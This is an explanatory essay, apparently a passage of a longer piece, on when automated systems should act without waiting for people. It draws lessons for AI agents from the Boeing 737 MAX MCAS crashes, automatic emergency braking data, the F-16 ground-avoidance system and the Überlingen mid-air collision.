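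Pilots also had to work out what was wrong while other alarms were going off. The faulty sensor set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without these other warnings. It assumed that they would recognise the problem and act immediately, and rated the danger as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect the crew. The test was too easy, as a test of benefits reviewers would be if it included only obvious mistakes.

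Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash. Indonesia's final report found that crews had never learned how to respond quickly to MCAS malfunctions (Karmini and Mason, 2019, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). In November 2018 the FAA required airlines to add instructions for this kind of fault to the flight manual.

The Ethiopian crew knew to use the cutout switches, but the aircraft's nose was already too low. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric motor that could have corrected the stabiliser. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes the cockpit recording, in which both pilots strained to turn the wheel and said it wasn't working. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. The crew made two very short corrections, and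 five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

Stopping the software, like stopping an AI agent, did not undo its earlier actions. The crew would have had a better chance if they had used the trim switches to bring the stabiliser fully back before disconnecting the motor. Ethiopia's final report criticised Boeing for providing no procedures for MCAS. The NTSB accepted that MCAS played a central part but thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their high speed, which made the wheel harder to turn. Even if the crew made avoidable mistakes, it is poor design to depend on pilots avoiding them while several alarms sound.

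### What regulators required before flights resumed

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and allowed it to return 20 months later, in November 2020. FAA (2020) sets out the changes it required:

| Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could act again after each use of the trim switches | MCAS acts only once until the angle of attack has returned to a low level |
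| Repeated commands could leave pilots unable to hold the nose up | MCAS stops while the control column can still provide enough control |
| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |
| Pilots received no MCAS training | Pilots complete special training, with eight new or revised emergency procedures |

Comparing the sensors would have prevented MCAS from acting on either fatal flight. When the two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which is wrong, so it switches off. Switching off is an acceptable default for MCAS because pilots need it only in unusual manoeuvres. A system that must keep working after a sensor fails would need another source of information.

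The FAA also found a very rare computer fault that could move the stabiliser and would require the crew to respond quickly. It therefore made Boeing add a monitor that detects and stops such movements. More generally, it required that safety not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The regulators preserved the pilots' control largely by limiting what the software could do, so pilots would have less to override.

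EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) set out Europe's own conditions after a separate review of the design. EASA also allowed crews to silence a stick shaker that had gone off by mistake, so that it doesn't distract them from the real problem.

### When people are too slow

Automatic emergency braking shows why a deployer shouldn't always wait for a person to act. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph is 20 metres behind a stationary vehicle and needs 13 metres to stop once it starts braking. A distracted driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the vehicle before touching the brake. If software reacts within 0.3 seconds, the car travels about 4 metres before braking and stops with 3 metres to spare. Asking the driver to approve the braking would remove most of this advantage.

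PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) measured how such features perform in ordinary use. PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 US states:

| Feature | Reduction in relevant crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|
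| Automatic braking, for hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian braking, for hitting pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning alone, for leaving the road | No significant reduction | No significant reduction |
| Lane departure warning with lane-keeping assistance, for leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |

The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they compared the number of crashes each feature is meant to prevent with the number of crashes it should not affect. For example, if cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 200 times per 100 unrelated crashes, and cars with it did so 102 times per 100, the reduction would be 49%.

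The first result is strong evidence for fitting automatic braking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the automatic braking itself. Every car with the feature also had a collision warning, so some drivers may have braked in response to the warning. PARTS also knew only which features a car had when it left the factory, not whether they were on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had switched automatic braking off, it may work better when active than the figure suggests.

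Pedestrian braking was much less effective, so the software needs more than a fast reaction. It also has to recognise the person and predict where she is going, which Cruise's car failed to do. The lane-keeping results suggest that a warning may achieve little unless the car can also steer, although the cars with and without steering assistance may have differed in other ways.

Automatic braking can also stop a car hard for no reason, and the driver behind may hit it. The drop in collisions with the vehicle ahead doesn't measure how often this happens. Designers can limit the danger by having the system brake only when a collision is imminent and by letting the driver steer away. Drivers can recover from a single unnecessary stop more easily than pilots could from the repeated commands of the original MCAS.

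Some US F-16 fighters have a similar system for avoiding the ground. If the aircraft is about to crash and the pilot hasn't reacted, the software rolls it upright and pulls up. This is especially useful when the pilot has fainted from high acceleration and can't approve the maneuver. The system waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, and a conscious pilot can override it. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. That count is persuasive because each pilot was seconds from a crash, but it doesn't show how often the system acts unnecessarily.

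### When human intervention adds danger

A human instruction can also disrupt an automatic response that would have worked. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinated their instructions so that one aircraft would climb and the other would descend. The crew of a Russian airliner received the instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller had just told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their system's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

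The controller was working alone with some of his equipment out of service, and he did not know what the two systems had told the crews. His instruction might have separated the aircraft if he had given it earlier. By the time he intervened, the safest course was for both crews to follow their systems, because each system's instruction depended on the other crew following theirs. International rules have since made clear that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system if a controller contradicts it. Crews need to know that rule before takeoff, because they won't have time to decide whom to trust in the last seconds before a collision.
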